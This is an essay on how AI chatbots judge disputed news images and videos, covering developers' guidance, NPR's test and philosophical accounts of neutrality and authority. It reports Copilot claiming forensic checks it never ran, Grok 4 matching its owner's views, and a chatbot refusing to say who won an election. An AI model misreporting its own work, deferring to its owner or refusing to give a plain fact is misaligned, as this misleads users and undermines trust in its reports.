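A company can more easily refuse a private request to change a verdict if it has already published a rule for such cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have published guidance on how their chatbots should handle controversial subjects. This guidance is much clearer about opinions and long-settled facts than about a two-hour-old video that a government calls fake.

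### What the developers have published

OpenAI announced the current version of its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values, two of which matter most for verdicts. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". These can conflict, since a chatbot that announces its conclusion is being open but leaves the user less to work out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has detailed rules on facts and neutrality, though the company may have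 reworded them since.

Anthropic sets out principles for its chatbot, Claude, in a document it calls a constitution, and it cited the principle on political viewpoints in a 2026 statement about elections. Google describes its aims in an undated page, *Our approach to the Gemini app*. xAI has published Grok's standing instructions, and Fortune (2025) quoted the July 2025 wording, which may have changed since.

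| Company and text | Contested opinions | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec of October 2025 | Describe the main views without taking a stance | Follow evidence from reliable sources |
| Anthropic, election statement of 2026 | Treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigour | Give accurate answers |
| Google, undated | Offer a range of views | Explain why a false claim is false, and mention the popular arguments for it |
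| xAI, instructions of July 2025 | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Make "politically incorrect" claims if they are well supported |

OpenAI and Google distinguish most clearly between opinions and facts. Google wants Gemini to offer several views on whether North Dakota is better than South Dakota, but to explain that the moon landing was not fake. In its 2025 text, OpenAI treats euthanasia as a moral question and the shape of the Earth as a factual one, and warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Whether a disputed video is real is also a factual question, however political the argument about it, because people's values have no bearing on whether, for example, a missile hit a school.

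The examples are easy, though, because the evidence about the moon landing has been complete for decades. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that many of the new examples in the Model Spec fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A chatbot that handles the moon landing perfectly may still mishandle Netanyahu's café video an hour after he posted it.

OpenAI's 2025 text requires a model to be open about its knowledge, confidence and capabilities. An update on 18 August 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes address mistakes chatbots have made with news photographs. Copilot described forensic checks it had not run, and Grok accepted a user's false date for the picture of the girl in Gaza.

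Claims by powerful people get less attention. Google's page contains nothing about officials' denials or disputed images, but OpenAI's 2025 text forbids a model to avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive. In July 2025 xAI explained that Grok 4, when users asked what it thought, had searched for the views of the company or its owner, Elon Musk, in order to match them. According to the software developer Simon Willison, xAI then added a line to Grok's instructions requiring answers to come from "independent analysis".

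Under the 2025 text, a ministry that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models can override their default of objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer has the model argue against affirmative action, and the people using the service may not know about the instruction. Explicit instructions can also override the default against lying, although misleading people this way may break OpenAI's usage policies. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI forbids customisation by others that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. The same model could therefore give one verdict on a video in ChatGPT and another in the ministry's chatbot, and a person who saw only a screenshot couldn't tell which rules applied.

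A model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests the company built to measure how closely they follow it. Published rules can also be incomplete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed an instruction about not being afraid to offend people, but Willison could not find it in the history of xAI's published instructions.

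Anthropic has tested several companies' models for even-handedness on political subjects. Fortune (2025) reported the scores that November: 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. These scores measure balance, which is useful for questions about tax or abortion, but they do not show how well a model judges photographs. Grok, which had one of the highest scores, had wrongly placed hungry children photographed in Gaza in Yemen that summer.

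### NPR's test of war images

In June 2025, during the earlier war between Israel and Iran, NPR's reporters asked several chatbots about photos and videos that supposedly showed the fighting. According to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), which carries the NPR report, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that one image was not from that war, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. Claude replied that it could not determine whether the content was authentic.

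Claude's reply avoided the error but was less useful. Someone deciding whether to share the picture as news from Iran mainly needed to know that it was not from that war, and ChatGPT and Gemini had got that right. The best reply would have been that the picture was not from that war and that its real origin was unknown.

NPR gave no totals, so the test can't show which chatbot was more reliable. The test also doesn't explain why Claude was cautious. Claude may have weighed the evidence and found too little, or it may have been unable to search for the image. A chatbot that abstains on every picture never misattributes one, but its abstentions don't help anyone judge whether a particular picture is real.

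In the same report, Hany Farid described a case in which a chatbot would have done far better to abstain. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had posted a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles to criticise how President Trump had deployed them. Some people gave the picture to ChatGPT, which labelled it fake, and they accused Newsom of sharing a fabrication. Farid's team authenticated the photo. He thought people were submitting images that "don't fit their narrative" and then using the chatbot's answer as ammunition.

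### Neutral towards people or towards their claims

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described neutrality between two sides in a conflict as helping or hindering them to an equal degree. That standard is demanding for anyone who has to judge facts. Suppose one football team commits nine fouls and the other commits one. A referee who applies the same rules to both will penalise the first team nine times as often. To hinder the teams equally, the referee would have to ignore eight of the first team's fouls or invent eight by the second.

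When a chatbot judges a series of videos disputed by a government and its critics, its developer can promise both sides the same standard of evidence. The developer can't also promise them the same number of favourable verdicts, unless both sides happen to be honest equally often.

Journalists have wrongly balanced claims when they should have balanced only their treatment of people. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Climate scientists were far from evenly divided, so the reporters' professional norm of balance made their coverage less accurate.

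OpenAI tries to avoid this in its 2025 text by having a model give attention to each view "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". That works for climate change, where the best-supported view is also widely accepted among experts, but less well for a new photo or video. Many Iranians abroad believed that AI had generated the New York Times photograph of the crowd in Tehran, but the forensic analysis behind that claim was worthless. In the first hours, a claim's level of acceptance mostly reflects which side has more followers, so a chatbot judging a file should go by the evidence alone.

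### Four ways to handle a disputed video

#### Give the verdict that the evidence supports

Professional fact-checkers decide every day whether disputed images and videos are real, and OpenAI's and Google's rules on factual questions also support giving a verdict. A bystander who has filmed a killing needs someone who can confirm that the film is genuine, especially if the people responsible are calling it fake. Staying silent can also mislead people. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds something that would materially change a user's understanding.

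One chatbot answers so many people that a single mistake can mislead all of them. Suppose a million people ask about a genuine video. If they consult 1,000 advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, about 100,000 people will get the wrong answer. If they all consult one chatbot that is also right 90 per cent of the time and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 10 per cent chance that all million do.

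The average number of people misled is the same. But when advisers disagree, people can notice the conflict and look further, whereas a million identical answers look like a consensus. With a single chatbot, a government that wants a false verdict also has to influence only one company instead of 1,000 advisers. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it did not want AI's benefits or control "concentrated in the hands of a few". A chatbot everyone relied on to authenticate footage would give its owner a lot of control, even if the owner never wanted it.

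Grok's replies about the fake airport video contradicted each other, which made them more like the answers of the 1,000 advisers, so this problem should get worse as chatbots become more consistent. But a company can fix a chatbot's error for everyone who asks later, and it could notify the people who asked earlier, which 1,000 separate advisers could not easily do.

#### Abstain when a powerful party disputes the facts

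No developer appears to have adopted this as a general rule for images. The closest published example is about voting. According to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024), Google wanted Gemini to avoid answering when people asked who to vote for in the American presidential election, and to send them to Google's search engine instead. Refusing to say who won the last election, as America.gov's chatbot did, does users much more harm because it withholds a fact rather than a recommendation.

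A company might still find the rule attractive in wartime, because it would never help spread a false accusation about a massacre and could tell every government that it took no side. A chatbot that is often wrong about new footage arguably should not rule on who killed whom.

But a rule of abstaining once a powerful party objects lets an interested party control when the chatbot gives a verdict. Suppose a chatbot would correctly confirm the riverbank photograph of the collapsed bridge to 80 of every 100 people who ask. The transport ministry, which denies the collapse, can reduce that number to zero with a single press release that offers no evidence. The photographer can't prevent this by producing the original file or three more witnesses, because the rule depends on who objects and not on how good the evidence is.

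The rule formally treats the ministry and the photographer alike, but only the ministry benefits from doubt. OpenAI's 2025 text says more generally that refusing to discuss a polarising event "is itself a form of agenda". Abstaining can also change opinions. In one of the two experiments by He and colleagues, an answer of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines.

Abstaining because there is too little evidence is a different policy, and a good one. A government's denial may be evidence if it includes something people can check, such as an older copy of the video or a live picture of the bridge. A bare denial is weak evidence, since a ministry embarrassed by a genuine video would probably issue one too.

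#### Present the evidence without ruling

Anthropic wants Claude's answers on political topics to help people "reach their own conclusions". The October 2026 Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model can undermine people's agency "by substituting its own judgment". Both texts are about opinions and choices, so neither commits a company to withholding conclusions about whether a file is genuine. Still, letting users reach their own conclusions about footage has merits. Users can check each item themselves and may learn how verification works, and the company has less power over what they believe.

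The weakness of giving evidence without a verdict is that most people can't tell how much weight each item deserves. Suppose a chatbot gives users four facts about the café video. One frame seems to show a strange hand, a ring seems to vanish, a detector has given a high score, and the café has posted its own photographs of the visit. A reader who counts the items will find three for fakery and one against.

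Suppose that each of the three suspicious signs is 1.2 times as likely if the video is fake as if it is genuine, and that the café's photographs are 100 times as likely if it is genuine. If the items are independent, the suspicious signs together favour fakery by 1.2³, or about 1.7 to one, and the photographs favour authenticity by 100 to one. A viewer who began with even odds should then put the chance that the video is fake at less than 2 per cent. If poor compression caused all three signs, they deserve even less weight. The chatbot's list would be accurate but would still lead many readers to the wrong conclusion.

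Psychological research suggests this worry is realistic. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants how many experts supported each side of various questions. Some also read a comment from an expert on each side. Although they had seen the numbers, these participants were worse than the others at distinguishing questions on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided.

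A chatbot also has to choose which evidence to present, and that takes judgment even if it gives no conclusion. If it omitted the café's photographs, it would decide the matter for most of its readers.

#### Leave the ruling to independent human bodies

Farid told NPR that people don't get reliable information from "social media or an AI bot". He warned that anyone who doesn't know when a chatbot is good, and how to check it with established forensic methods, is "just asking to be lied to". Louis de Diesbach similarly argues that human experts can explain and revise their findings, and that anyone who disagrees knows whom to contact.

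There are far too few human experts to judge all the disputed material. If each case took two of WITNESS's 40 or so experts one day, they could finish about 20 cases a day. In early 2026, X users were asking Grok about 400 questions a day in English on whether an image or video was authentic. Many of those questions must have been about the same posts, but a panel would still miss most of the material. Human panels can also lose their independence. If the transport ministry appointed the panel that judged the bridge video, few people would think that having human members made up for its lack of independence.

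Chatbots can pass on the panel's findings to people who would otherwise never see them, as Grok did with Factnameh's work on the Minab school. But somebody has to decide which panels a chatbot should trust, and whoever decides has much of the power that the panels were supposed to remove. Farid is less strict in his own practice than in his advice to the public, since he uses chatbots to recognise objects and patterns, such as building styles or the cars typical of a place.

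Following the evidence to a verdict is the most defensible of the four policies if the chatbot shows its evidence, abstains when it has too little, and relays any expert findings. Even then, a private company would be giving millions of people the same answer about a war.

### What would make a verdict legitimate?

Raz also gave an influential account of authority. He argued that someone normally has authority over me if I would act better on the reasons that already apply to me by following their directions than by deciding alone. Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, I should be willing to believe what an authority believes if I can conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out myself.

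By this standard a chatbot may have authority for one person and not for another. Someone who can't do a reverse image search, and would otherwise guess, might do much better by accepting the verdict of a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, while a trained verifier might do worse by accepting it. Mike Huckabee had no reason to defer to Grok about whether his video with Netanyahu was satire, because he had been in the room. These comparisons should use the chatbot's accuracy on disputed footage, not its overall average.

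The political philosopher David Estlund raised a further difficulty in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He imagined someone answering an expert who wants to rule with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund was writing about governments, which, unlike chatbots, can force people to obey. A chatbot's reply to one person is closer to advice than to a ruling, but it becomes more like a ruling when a platform hides a video because of it, or a newspaper stops buying a photographer's work. The photographer never agreed to let the chatbot judge, and may not know which chatbot was used.

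People accept the results of breath tests for alcohol without an explanation of each reading, so one could reasonably argue that enough accuracy would settle the matter. But people trust these results partly because police forces calibrate the machines, courts know their margins of error, and drivers can usually ask for another test. These arrangements exist because nobody could otherwise tell whether the machines were accurate.

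An accuracy score also doesn't show which errors a system makes. Suppose two chatbots each judge 1,000 disputed videos and get 950 right, so both are 95 per cent accurate. The first chatbot's 50 errors are spread evenly among the parties, while the second's all clear the government that is its biggest customer. Nobody harmed by that government should accept the second chatbot as a judge.

A developer that wants people to rely on its chatbot's verdicts should therefore have to meet several conditions. The first is **tested accuracy**, since meeting the others wouldn't make up for a chatbot that was usually wrong. Outsiders should test the chatbot on recent disputed footage, both genuine and fake, and keep the test files secret so that developers can't train on them. They should report separately how often it calls genuine footage fake, how often it accepts a fake, and how often it abstains.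 They would need to repeat the tests after each major update.

**Independence** means that interested parties can't change the answer in private. The episode in which Grok looked up Musk's opinions shows that a model may defer to its owner even if nobody intended it to, so instructing a model to be independent isn't enough without testing whether it is. Companies could also publish every request from a government or large customer to change how the chatbot handles a disputed event. Alvin Goldman's article *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) explains why such connections matter to lay people, who may be unable to judge an expert's arguments but can still look at the expert's track record and interests, and at whether other experts agree. Goldman adds that agreement is worth little if the others are merely following the first expert, and the same applies to two chatbots that read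 the same mistaken post.

The reasons given for a verdict should let a person check it. "Shadows look inconsistent" is a poor reason because few readers can assess it, and a chatbot may write it without measuring anything. A link to the agency's original photograph is much better. The reasons should also distinguish a watermark reading from the model's own impression.

To check whether a chatbot applies equal standards, a tester could give it the same footage with the parties' names swapped in the caption. If the chatbot repeatedly demands a second source when the caption accuses Israel but not when it accuses Iran, it is favouring a side. The chatbot should still be more suspicious of an account with a record of posting fakes than of one without, but that record should count equally against whoever has it.

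Finally, people harmed by a wrong verdict need **correction and appeal**. A photographer should be able to send the company the original file and have a person examine it within hours. If the photographer is right, the company should correct later answers and tell the people who received the wrong one. It isn't currently clear who would accept responsibility. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users that Gemini's responses "should not be attributed to Google". That is an understandable legal precaution for a product that sometimes produces false information, but a photographer whom Gemini falsely accuses of fakery needs someone to appeal to.

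These conditions would be expensive to meet, and many human fact-checkers don't meet all of them. A small newsroom with 10,000 readers shouldn't have to run an appeals office. The conditions should get stricter as more people rely on the answer, and the companies that run the largest chatbots have the most users and the most money.

### Three replies to one video

Suppose that, on the Monday of the bridge collapse, a new account posts a 20-second video of the bridge falling into the river. By 2 pm the transport ministry has said that the video is AI-generated and the bridge is still standing, but it has not published a picture of the bridge. The railings and a church tower in the video match older street-level images of the bridge. A reverse image search on several stills finds no earlier copy. A public AI detector gives the video a score of 88 per cent. A local newspaper reports that police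 have closed the road and that ambulances are at the riverbank. Nobody has found a second video of the collapse.

A user asks a chatbot whether the video is real. An overconfident reply might read:

> This video is AI-generated. The water moves unnaturally and the dust cloud is too uniform. Detection software confirms an 88 per cent probability of AI, and the transport ministry has verified that the bridge is standing. Please don't share this fake.

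An evasive reply might read:

> There are different views about this video. Some people believe it shows a bridge collapse, while the transport ministry has described it as AI-generated. This is a sensitive and developing subject. You may wish to consult a range of trusted sources and form your own opinion.

A calibrated reply would separate the event, the caption and the file:

> Something serious has probably happened at the bridge, but I can't yet confirm that it fell. A local newspaper reports that police have closed the road and that ambulances are at the riverbank. The ministry denies a collapse but has published no picture of the bridge. The video appears to show the right place, because the railings and church tower match older images, though a forger could have copied the real bridge. I found no earlier copy, which is weak evidence that the video is new. I can't tell whether AI made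 or altered it. One detector gave it an 88 per cent score for AI, but detectors sometimes flag genuine footage, and I haven't run a forensic test. Footage from another angle would help most. This is what I could find by 2 pm.

The overconfident reply treats the detector's score as a probability and the ministry as a neutral source. Even if the video later proved fake, the reply would have been right by luck, and it would have encouraged people to ignore a real emergency.

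Every sentence in the evasive reply is true, but the reply leaves out the road closure, the ambulances and the matching church tower, so a user learns only that people disagree. If the bridge has fallen, the reply serves the ministry well, and someone about to drive across isn't told about the police.

The calibrated reply opens with the event because it is longer and a hurried user may read only the beginning. The ministry could still misuse it by publishing only the sentence "I can't tell whether AI made or altered it". A permanent link to the complete reply, with the time and the sources, would make the omission easier to expose. If a second video appears at 4 pm, the chatbot should change its answer and explain why.

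A careful tone doesn't prove that a reply is calibrated. If only half the claims a chatbot called probable turned out to be true, its "probably" would also be misleading, and the error would be harder to notice than the false certainty of the first reply.
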